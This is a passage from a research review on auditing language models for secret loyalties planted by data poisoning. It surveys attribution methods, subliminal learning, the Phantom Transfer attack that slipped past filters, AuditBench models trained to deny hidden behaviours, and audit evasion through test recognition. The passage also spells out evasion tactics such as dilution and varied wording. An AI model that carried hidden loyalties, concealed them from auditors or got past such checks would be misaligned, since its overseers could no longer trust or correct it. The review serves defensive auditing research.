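One such measure is self-influence, which estimates how much training on an example changes the model's prediction for that same example. A mislabelled picture tends to score highly because the model can't learn the wrong label from the rest of the dataset and has to memorise it. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *f-INE* on pictures of handwritten digits, 20% of which they had deliberately mislabelled. Ranking the pictures by self-influence brought the mislabelled ones towards the top. Their method did about as well as the established method TracIn and better than two others.

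Poisoned conversations might be harder to find in this way than mislabelled pictures, because 250 conversations favouring the same person support one another, while a mislabelled picture contradicts the rest of the data. Once the model has learned from most of the conversations, it may no longer predict the rest poorly. Looking for a tight cluster of similar examples could be more useful than looking for isolated oddities.

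Normal fine-tuning data also contains a lot of unusual material. Text in Kashmiri and lists of protein functions would stand out from everyday English conversations, and Egler and colleagues treated both as harmless. An auditor who reviewed the strangest 1% of a million examples would have to read 10,000, and those might include none of the 250 conversations that an insider wrote in the usual style.

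### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples caused a particular model behavior. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every example in a large dataset is too expensive, so researchers use influence functions, which, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, estimate the change without retraining.

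The estimate compares gradients, which describe how the model's error on a piece of text changes as each weight changes. If the gradients for an answer and a training example point in similar directions, training on that example probably made the answer more likely. In its usual form, the influence of a training example *d* on an answer *q* is *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*d*), where *g* is the gradient and *H* describes how sharply the error curves as the weights change. Computing *H* exactly is impractical for a large model, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

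The results for language models have often been poor. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) attributes this to scale, because the effect of one example is spread over so many weights that it is hard to distinguish from noise. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested how well different methods could find the training texts that supported facts stated by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. BM25, a search technique that doesn't use the model at all, put 86.6% of those texts among its top 50 results, compared with 25.7% for the best gradient method.

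Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found part of the reason in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact, and they varied how many documents repeated the same one. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents recovered fell from about 90% to below 10% for a method called TRAK, and from 70% to 45% for another called EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions made both methods perform worse. BM25 did well throughout because each invented fact contained distinctive words.

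This makes a loyalty harder to trace, since the attacker relies on repetition, but Yu and colleagues also found a remedy. Usually only a few words in a document carry the important information, and standard methods average them with the rest. The usual gradient also gives little weight to words the model has learned to predict confidently, which are often the words that matter. If *c* is the probability the model assigns to the correct word, the usual error is −log *c*. Yu and colleagues replaced it with −log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). This multiplies the gradient by 1/(1 − *c*), so a word predicted with 99% confidence gets 100 times as much weight as before.

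In one test, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents. Counting only the ten highest-scoring words in each document raised this to 30%, changing the error measure raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across methods and datasets, the two changes together improved recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. The facts tested were simple and had single-word answers, so it isn't clear that the same changes would help with a disposition spread over whole conversations.

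Panda and colleagues tested a bias closer to a loyalty. They added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to LIMA, a public set of about 1,000 fine-tuning examples, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The model then gave 40% more negative answers about Biden. They did the same for abortion. To find the poisoned examples, they measured how much each training example had influenced the model's answers to ten multiple-choice questions about each subject.

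An influence score can change a lot between training runs, even if only the order of the examples differs. Panda and colleagues therefore compared gradients at 100 points during training. At each point, they measured how closely batches with and without the suspect example matched the test question. They counted the example as influential if the two sets of measurements clearly differed. LESS, an older method that uses only the average, gave a score near zero to a gently cynical story about Biden's childhood. The new method ranked the story in the top 10% because it had a strong effect at a few points in training.

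The new method placed more than 60% of the Biden examples in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and the 20% expected from a random ranking. This is a clear improvement, but an auditor would still have a lot to read, since only about one in seven of the top-ranked examples would be poisoned. If a dataset of a million examples contained 250 poisoned ones and the method performed equally well, about 150 of the 200,000 top-ranked examples would be poisoned. The auditor would also need copies of the model saved throughout its training, which the developer might not have kept.

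Panda and colleagues knew to ask about Biden. An auditor who did not suspect anyone in particular could write ten questions about each of Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals and check whether the most influential training examples for any of them had something in common. This might expose a steady bias like the one against Biden. But a narrower loyalty might not affect the answers to such questions, and attribution cannot trace a behaviour that the auditor has not got the model to show.

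## What if every poisoned example looks harmless?

Most of the search methods described so far work only if the poisoned examples contain some sign of the principal or the loyal behaviour, such as a name, an opinion or a biased comparison. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a model can also pick up a trait from examples with no such sign. In that case, an auditor could read the entire dataset and find nothing to flag.

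### Traits carried by unrelated text

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model that was fond of owls wrote text unrelated to them, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers became fonder of owls too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that students can also inherit misaligned behaviour this way, even after researchers filter out every reference to it.

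The original effect required the teacher and student to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's text, whatever its subject, moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's. The trait hardly transferred from OpenAI's GPT-4o to a Qwen student.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. It also depended on the system prompt. One model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals under the system prompt used in its fine-tuning, but in about 1% under a different one. Nief and colleagues also saw the effect fade when the add-on was too small or too large. A reply from July 2026, cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026),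 argues that the effect occurs at every add-on size, given the right learning rate and enough data.

Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), and many have transferred nothing more serious than a liking for an animal. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack while working as an agent were also transferred, though the results were sensitive to the exact setup.

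### Harmless facts that add up

Examples that are harmless individually can also teach a model something unexpected together. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. The Hitler persona mentioned earlier comes from the same paper, where the model learned it from innocuous biographical details that never named him. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from patterns in the training data, so the data doesn't have to contain either one.

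A reviewer who saw enough of these examples together might notice that they all fit one person or period, but number sequences contain no such clue. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students imitate their teachers at the level of individual internal activations rather than broader meaning.

### Testing the filters

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether filters can stop this kind of poisoning, and it cites secret loyalties as its motivation. The attack passes a liking for a chosen target from one model to another through ordinary questions and short answers that do not mention the target. Unlike the original form of subliminal learning, it works between models from different companies.

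The researchers chose four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom) and fine-tuned four models on about 52,000 examples each. One example in the UK dataset pairs a question about what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary." The researchers then asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite religion" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

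They then tried to stop the attack by cleaning the data before training:

- A word-frequency filter flagged examples containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. In a stronger version, the reference was a clean copy of the same dataset, written without the liking.
- An AI judge looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and then removed every example that matched one. A stronger version knew the target, how the attack worked and which model had written the data.
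- Another AI model paraphrased every answer.

The filters worked very well on several older attacks. Both kinds found every poisoned example in a dataset that used a nonsense word as a trigger. The fully informed judge also found every example in the Hitler dataset, in a dataset about Israeli dishes that gives models a pro-Israel slant, and in two reconstructed attacks that hid the answers to quiz questions in innocent wording. The word-frequency filter caught the Hitler examples but found none of the examples about Israeli dishes.

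They caught almost nothing on Phantom Transfer. The table's last column averages the results for all four targets in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | Answers naming the target after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (for comparison) | 10% | 58% |
| Word frequency, ordinary reference | 4.1% to 5.1% | 59% |
| Word frequency, clean copy as reference | 4.3% to 5.4% | 60% |
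| AI judge, no knowledge of the attack | 0.1% to 1.2% | 57% |
| AI judge, full knowledge of the attack | 1.4% to 5.8% | 51% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | Not applicable | 36% |

These detection rates are no better than the false alarm rates. The ordinary word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset. The uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of it, a much larger share than it flagged in any poisoned dataset.

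Paraphrasing had a larger effect than the "marginal reductions" Draganov and colleagues describe, but it was unreliable. In GPT-4.1, it cut the share of answers naming Stalin from 33% to 8%, but in GPT-4.1 mini, the share naming the UK rose from 36% to 52%.

Four methods that look for outliers among the examples' embeddings also failed on GPT-4.1 mini, which still named the target in 30% to 82% of answers. The researchers then trained a classifier on poisoned examples for the same four targets, an advantage no real defender would have. It sorted examples into five classes (clean or one of the four targets) with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the liking for Stalin and roughly halved the liking for Catholicism, but didn't change the figure for the UK. A classifier this inaccurate would probably also discard a lot of clean data.

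### Why removing a few examples changes so little

The informed judge sensibly removed visibly British examples from the UK dataset, such as a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a party list that included bin liners. But the liking for the UK did not depend on them. The judge removed 5.8% of the dataset, and a model with the same liking had written all of the remaining 94.2%.

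The same problem would arise in a dataset that mixed poisoned and clean examples. If a filter removes a share *d* of the poisoned examples and *f* of the clean ones, the poisoned fraction changes from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)). When *d* and *f* are equal, the fraction stays the same. If the filter removes 6% of the poisoned examples and 4% of the clean ones, a dataset that was half poisoned is still 49.5% poisoned.

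Draganov and colleagues found that the fraction of poisoned training examples determines the strength of this attack. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues' backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents instead, so a filter that caught 90% of the 250 they used would have stopped it.

Nobody knows which features of the text carry the liking. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all large models learn similar associations during pretraining between well-known people or places and small choices of wording or framing. That would explain why the liking can pass between unrelated models and often survives paraphrasing.

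*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that, in the original effect, the teacher's trait acts like a constant push on its internal activity in one direction, and the student learns the same push. But when Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce their own effect with such a push, the resulting data transferred the liking less well, even though it expressed it openly. They describe this result as confusing.

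### Auditing the finished models

Draganov and colleagues also audited models that had acquired a liking for Reagan. Petri, the automated auditing tool that Lamerton and Roger used, barely distinguished them from a clean model. With its standard instructions, it gave them between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for behaviour that needed attention, compared with 6.4 for the clean model.

Direct questioning did much better. The researchers asked each model what its favourite thing was, whom or what it was loyal to, and what it should remember to mention or avoid mentioning. GPT-5 then judged whether anything seemed wrong, and flagged 100% of audits of the poisoned models and 30% of audits of the clean one.

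That is a high false positive rate. If one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 3% of flagged models would actually be poisoned. The clean model was a version of Google's Gemma-3, so three of the four poisoned models had no clean counterpart, and some of their odd answers may have had nothing to do with Reagan. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so there may have been as few as ten audits per model.

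GPT-5 also rarely identified the cause. It recognised that someone had steered the model's opinions in 0% to 60% of audits, depending on the model, and its explanations mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. An auditor with a vague suspicion could not find the explanation by searching the data for mentions of Reagan, because there are none. The auditor would have to go back to the model and ask about likely principals one at a time. This would probably work for a simple liking, since direct questions can easily expose a model that names Reagan as its favourite president in most of its answers.

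The researchers also created a conditional version, in which the model showed a liking for Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan. This effect persisted despite both the fully informed judge and paraphrasing. Direct questioning flagged GPT-4.1 in 20% of audits, GPT-4.1 mini in 10%, Gemma-3 in 80% and OLMo-2, an open model, in none, compared with 10% for the clean model. No audit identified a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

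### How close is this to a secret loyalty?

When asked, the models in these experiments openly said what they liked, but nobody showed that they would act on that preference, for example by skewing a comparison in its favour. *Beyond Owls* suggests that hidden signals can transmit more than preferences, though none of the behaviours transferred in its experiments was a loyalty.

An attacker also could not be sure the method would work for a particular principal. Draganov and colleagues tried it with 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma-3. In the largest model, the share of answers naming Neil Armstrong rose by 54 percentage points and Marie Curie's share rose by 46, but Barack Obama's rose by only 8 and Angela Merkel's did not rise. The share rose by more than ten points for only ten of the 30. It rose for more of the figures in the largest model than in the smaller ones, so the attack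 may become more dependable as models grow.

Dilution is probably the greatest obstacle for an insider. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the dataset for the conditional version was half poisoned. These results give no evidence that 250 poisoned examples in a million would be enough. The researchers also trained their open models with LoRA, so the attack might not work if a developer trained all the weights.

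A model that writes much of its successor's training data would not face the same obstacle. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned partly from text written by earlier GPT models. If the earlier model had a secret loyalty, a large share of the new data could carry traces of it. Successive models from one company may also be similar enough for the original form of subliminal learning to work. Egan and colleagues give the example of a politically biased model that passes on its bias by writing code or mathematical reasoning. A loyalty passed on this way could create the chain of loyal successors that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear most, but no one has shown this happening.

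### Would a human reader notice?

Draganov and colleagues thought their examples looked harmless, but they did not test this on other readers. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, studied a related problem with 21 machine-learning researchers. Their small datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, changed a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. One contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

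Participants read samples from several datasets and chose which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce. In 63% of trials, they picked a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Most datasets produced several of the behaviours, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Participants typically spent less than three minutes on each dataset, and an auditor who took longer might do better.

One of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored 86% on the same datasets, partly because it often answered that the model trained on a dataset would resist being shut down, which was true for two-thirds of the datasets. On the stricter test of naming the behaviour each dataset was designed to produce, it scored 57%, the researchers scored 21%, and guessing would score 12.5%.

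AI readers may therefore be better than people at predicting what a dataset will teach. In a larger test on 6,575 datasets, a leading model could make four guesses at the intended behaviour of each, without a list to choose from, and missed it completely for only 19%. But these datasets were not all like Phantom Transfer's, and many may have contained clues in their meaning. The fully informed judge failed on Phantom Transfer, which suggests that there are limits to what better reading can detect.

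### Measuring how a model reacts to the data

If the trait is not in the meaning of the text, an auditor could instead examine how the text affects a model's internal activity. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a hidden bias before any training. They ran a dataset through a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on it, averaged the model's internal activity, and added this average to the model's activity while it answered questions about its favourite animals, leaders and places. They used any change in the answers to predict what training would do.

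| Target | Named before training | Named after training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

A keyword search and an AI judge found nothing in any of these datasets. Wang and colleagues' method predicted the direction of the effect correctly for three of the four, although it greatly underestimated the effect on Reagan. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the true result was a collapse. Training on ordinary data caused a similar collapse, so the hidden bias may not have been the cause.

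The method takes little effort, and as few as four examples were enough to predict a rise for Reagan. But every example in that dataset carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder. They also tried adding the average at different strengths and reported the best result, which may make the method look better than it is. An auditor would also have to ask about the right subject, although checking a list of 25 high-priority principals would not take long.

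In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) developed a method that does not require a specific suspicion to start from. It works on preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for each question. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then looked for features that were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, since training should strengthen those features.

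For patterns across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much features changed after training (R² of 0.9). The method also revealed that Dolci, a widely used public dataset, contained examples that taught models to comply with unsafe requests. A model trained on Dolci's preference data did become less safe.

For behaviours tied to particular kinds of request, R² fell to 0.58, which is the more relevant figure for a loyalty that appears only in certain circumstances. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in some of their data, including cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins, but these were obvious in the text, and the aim was to stop the model learning them. They did not test whether the method could find a hidden liking. The method also needs a rejected answer to compare with each preferred one, and ordinary fine-tuning data does not include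 rejected answers.

Egan and colleagues look for the hidden trait in the weights. An auditor has the suspect model write several datasets on different tasks, then fine-tunes the same base model separately on each. The average change in the weights, Δ̄, reflects both the trait and useful skills. The skills vary from task to task, but the trait should appear in every change to about the same degree. Multiplying Δ̄ by the inverse of *S*, the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets, shrinks whatever varies most, so *S*⁻¹Δ̄ should point mainly towards the trait.

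They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with hidden preferences for animals. Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model's weights suppressed the preference while barely reducing its performance on the task. Moving the weights far along that direction made the model mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, so an auditor could discover the trait without knowing what to ask about.

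The calculation always produces a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so the auditor still has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait is about equally strong in all the data the suspect model writes. Egan and colleagues did not test traits that appear only under certain conditions. A model whose loyalty affected its writing on only one subject might leave too little trace in the other datasets for the method to work.

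## Can questioning the model reveal the loyalty without the data?

If the poisoned examples look harmless, or the developer won't share them, an auditor can still question the finished model. Lamerton and Roger mostly failed to expose their loyal Qwen models this way, even when the auditor knew who the principal was. Other researchers have had more success, at least with some kinds of model.

A loyalty is much easier to detect when the model doesn't conceal it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of two benign models.

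### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. One of the 14 behaviours was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Other models flattered every user, invented citations about AI safety, or gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. All 56 were versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

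The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and two from 40,000 invented documents describing how PRISM-4 behaved. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit their behaviour, using a weaker method on one model in each pair and a stronger method on the other. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 summary that, before this step, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

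The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could set system prompts, hold long conversations with the model and keep notes on its suspicions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. Another AI model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

For a guess to count, the agent had to name the specific behaviour and what triggered it. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which used the same agent on models with hidden preferences, also gave no credit for conclusions such as "the model seems biased". But an audit still counted as a success if nine guesses were wrong and one was right. The agent also knew that every model had something planted in it, and the main comparison included no clean models, so it gives no false positive rate. A real auditor who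 made ten accusations against every model would struggle to get anyone to act on them.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's automated audits | 30.9% |
| Batches of half-written answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

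For the three batch tools, a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and passed all the responses to the agent. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it rarely wrote them. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw-text completion, the agent never used it. Petri's summaries seem to have distracted the agent, since it used many of its questions to follow Petri's leads and explored less on its own. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

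With raw-text completion, the best tool, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of audits overall, but the rate varied widely with how the model was trained. For models trained on documents, it was 86.6% when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. These models had learned by predicting documents about PRISM-4, so they readily wrote more of them. The overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% for models trained on conversations, which are more like what an insider would produce by slipping poisoned conversations into fine-tuning data. When these models had also received the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

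Sheshadri and colleagues plot the results for the Russian loyalty in an appendix but do not state its success rates. Their summary lists it among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to elicit, which leaves the agent with nothing to recognise. They also developed their tools on six behaviours that included this loyalty, so any success with it probably overstates how well the tools would do on an unfamiliar one.

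Making a model write users' messages can reveal what activates its loyalty. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, because it treated everyone else normally. But when a tool made the model write users' messages, some of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent then posed as researchers from different companies and found that the model constantly praised only those from Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the weaker training against confession. A similar technique revealed nothing about the loyal Qwen models unless the auditor already knew the principal.

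White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, did not do better. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The worst tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, brought overall success down to 22.3% because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

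In an online discussion of *AuditBench*, one researcher was surprised that training models to resist questioning had weakened white-box tools about as much as black-box ones. The researcher saw this as a setback for auditing models by their internals. Another replied that it was mainly evidence against the current tools, since researchers had explored only a small part of the approaches that might be possible.

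A newer tool has done better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned to do. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% for the best alternative they tested. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for the best black-box tool. The add-on also has a high false positive rate. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the add-on's own training and were not present in the model.

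### Questioning a copy instead

Training a second model on a model's answers may pass on its hidden behaviour more readily than its habit of denying that behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested this in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, using 14 AuditBench models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They trained the original Llama model to imitate each model's answers to ordinary chat questions, then questioned this "student" about itself.

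When a system prompt pressed for disclosure, 65% of the students' answers on average contained a confession, compared with 22% for the models they had imitated. An AI auditor given only three random answers and no list of possible behaviours identified at least the right topic 78% of the time for the students and 38% for the original models.

The 65% is somewhat inflated because it uses the highest rate each student reached during training. To check whether the method produces false confessions, Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on a model with no planted behaviour. That student's highest rate was 1.5% or less for 12 of the 14 behaviours, but 16.5% for the other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond with users.

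Removing every answer that visibly displayed the behaviour did not significantly change the students' confession rates. The students had apparently learned the behaviour through subliminal learning, which could also help an attacker get poisoned data past a filter.

The method has important limits. When the suspect models had received the stronger training against confession, their students confessed only 7% of the time. Students with 8 billion parameters confessed 18% of the time, less often than the suspect models themselves. Prasanna and colleagues also left out the models trained on conversations, because these rarely describe their own behaviour even before they are trained to conceal it. A student might therefore inherit a loyalty that came from poisoned conversations and still not confess it. The best results also require the suspect model's own earlier version, which an outside auditor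 could get only if the developer had published it or agreed to share it.

### Localize-and-Detect

An auditor who has the earlier version of the model can also compare the two versions directly. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for models that insert particular content into one kind of task, such as mentioning Guatemala whenever a user asks for a short verse. The task itself activates the behavior, so there is no trigger word to find. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content.

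In the first stage, the auditor looks for the task, starting with a list of 141 kinds of task and up to 30 prompts for each. The original model writes an answer of up to 64 tokens to every prompt. The auditor then runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and answers, and records the probability that each model gives to every possible next token at each position. Since the text is identical, any difference in these probabilities comes from fine-tuning.

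The auditor measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities and *m* is their average, the divergence is ½KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½KL(*q*‖*m*), where KL(*p*‖*m*) is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*m*) over all tokens. It is zero when the models agree exactly. The auditor averages the divergence over all positions and prompts for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. This stage works about as well if a developer reveals only the five most likely tokens at each position.

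A large divergence does not prove poisoning, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model. So in the second stage, the auditor collects 90 answers from each model for each of the three tasks and searches for words or short phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the method flags the model and reports the task.

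Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, half based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and half on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had fine-tuned each model on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method reported the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, or 54% overall. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

Many of the models the method missed rarely produced the planted content. Among the 53 Llama models that produced it in at least 60% of relevant answers, the method reported the right task for 45. More poisoned examples also made the task easier to find. The method shortlisted the right task for 18 of the 36 Llama models trained on ten poisoned examples, 25 of those trained on 30, and 30 of those trained on 50. White-box access did not help here either. Comparing the two models' internal activity put the right task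 on the shortlist for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, while comparing their probabilities did so for 73.

Checking more tasks can make the audit worse. When Sun and colleagues ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and reported the right task for only 16 of the 108 Llama models. Ordinary fine-tuning introduces recurring phrases too. One clean model kept writing "make sure" when it summarised dialogue, which the original model did not do.

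Either stage could miss a real loyalty. The first can find an activation condition only if it is on the auditor's list. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. The method also did worse when the benign training data was more varied. With 40 or 100 kinds of benign task, it reported the right task for at most two of 12 models, compared with eight when there were 20 kinds. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight, but a company's fine-tuning data is likely to be more varied still.

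The second stage depends on the same words recurring. A model loyal to Russia might stress the cost of sanctions in one answer and cast doubt on a source in another, so no single phrase would come close to 60%. Sun and colleagues found that an attack could escape detection by alternating between five names for the same thing. In a separate test, 12 attacks that varied their wording were all weaker than the originals, and the method detected the two that still worked well. They suggest grouping content by meaning in future, which might detect a recurring argument but would not detect a model that favoured its principal by leaving things out.

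### Changing only the name

An auditor who suspects loyalty to a particular principal can test for favouritism without knowing how the model will express it. The test is a matched comparison, like the hackathon participant's pairs of scenarios, in which only the name of the favoured party changes. For example, the auditor could give a model two bids from rival suppliers, ask which is better, then swap the suppliers' names and ask again. An impartial model should choose the same bid both times. If its choice follows the name, it may be favouring that supplier. The auditor should also vary the order of the bids, in case the model prefers the first one it reads.

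The AuditBench agent had similar instructions to change one variable at a time and compare the substance of the answers, including their recommendations, caveats and tone. This could reveal that the model had left out an argument, because the argument would appear when the auditor used the other name.

However, a clean model may also have good reasons to treat names differently. It might trust a supplier with a long record over one it has never heard of, and the case for sanctions on Russia differs from the case for sanctions on France. The auditor therefore needs to run the same comparisons on an earlier version of the model, or on other companies' models, and see whether the suspect model shows a larger difference.

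Each comparison covers one principal in one kind of situation. An auditor who tests 200 suspected principals under 50 possible activation conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, needs 200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 conversations. This is affordable for a small model. Sun and colleagues needed 2.27 minutes on one high-end processor to generate 90 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, so 200,000 answers of similar length would take about 84 hours. A leading model would cost much more to run, and another model would have to judge the answers.

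False alarms are a bigger problem, because the search consists of 10,000 separate tests. Suppose a clean model has a 50% chance of favouring the suspect in each conversation. It would favour the suspect in at least 15 out of 20 conversations in about 2% of tests, giving roughly 200 false alarms. If the auditor required at least 19 out of 20, there would be about one false alarm for every five clean models. But any one test would then have less than a 1% chance of catching a loyal model that favoured its principal in 70% of relevant conversations.

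The auditor could do better by searching in two rounds. The first would pick out every combination that scored at least 15 out of 20, and the second would test each of those with 200 new conversations, adding only about 40,000 conversations in total. The second round would easily distinguish the model's 70% tilt from chance. But if the loyalty appeared under only one of the 50 conditions, it would have about a 42% chance of reaching that round, so the search would probably miss it. If it appeared under five, the chance that at least one of them reached the second round would be about 93%.

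### Few principals, many passwords

Kwon points out that only a limited number of actors could plausibly have a model made loyal to them, which makes this kind of search more feasible. Testing for Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals would take 25,000 conversations. Even the longer list of about 2,000 would take two million, which a well-funded auditor could probably manage.

A short list of names helps little if the loyalty appears only after a password, because the model would behave normally in every comparison made without it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word passwords, and trying each once would take 500 times as many conversations as the search through 200 principals. A password of eight random letters has about 209 billion possibilities.

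An auditor might instead get the model to reveal the password, because models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Sun and colleagues tried an existing tool that makes a model generate text, collects the strings that recur, and tests each one as a possible trigger. The tool also reads some of the model's internal activity, so it needs more than black-box access. It detected two of four models with known triggers. In one of them, the trigger appeared in 288 of 510 generated texts. A password in only a few training examples would probably be harder to recover. The tool flagged none of 18 models whose planted behaviour depended on a task, so an auditor would need other methods for a loyalty with no password.

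### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-chosen question is useless if the model recognises the audit and behaves impartially until it is over. Prasanna and colleagues cite evidence that, as reinforcement learning proceeds, models more often mention in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. A model could also notice without writing it down, so these mentions may understate the problem. However, as of October 2026 no model organism could reliably evade audits by recognising them and changing its behaviour. Researchers trained AuditBench's models not to confess, so those models resist questioning without needing to recognise a test. The success rates in these experiments may therefore overstate how well questioning would work on a more capable model that does recognise tests. Auditors can at least make their tests less conspicuous, as Kissane and colleagues did with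 Petri. A matched comparison can use real bids or policy papers with the names changed, and a model that sees only one version of a document cannot compare it with the other.

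## Does looking inside the model help?

A model that recognises a test can give impartial answers, but it may have less control over the internal activity that produces them. White-box methods look for signs of a loyalty in that activity or in the weights. Researchers have tried them mostly on backdoors, and the few results on loyal models are mixed. In AuditBench, which included models loyal to Russia, white-box tools did no better overall than black-box ones. In LoyalLens, the hackathon project, a simple test of internal activity perfectly distinguished loyal models from their neutral counterparts, but it did not work on models loyal to a different principal.

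### Linear probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, its activations, which represent what the model has computed so far. Some properties of a text, such as whether it is in French, shift these numbers in a consistent direction. A linear probe measures how far the activations lie along such a direction.

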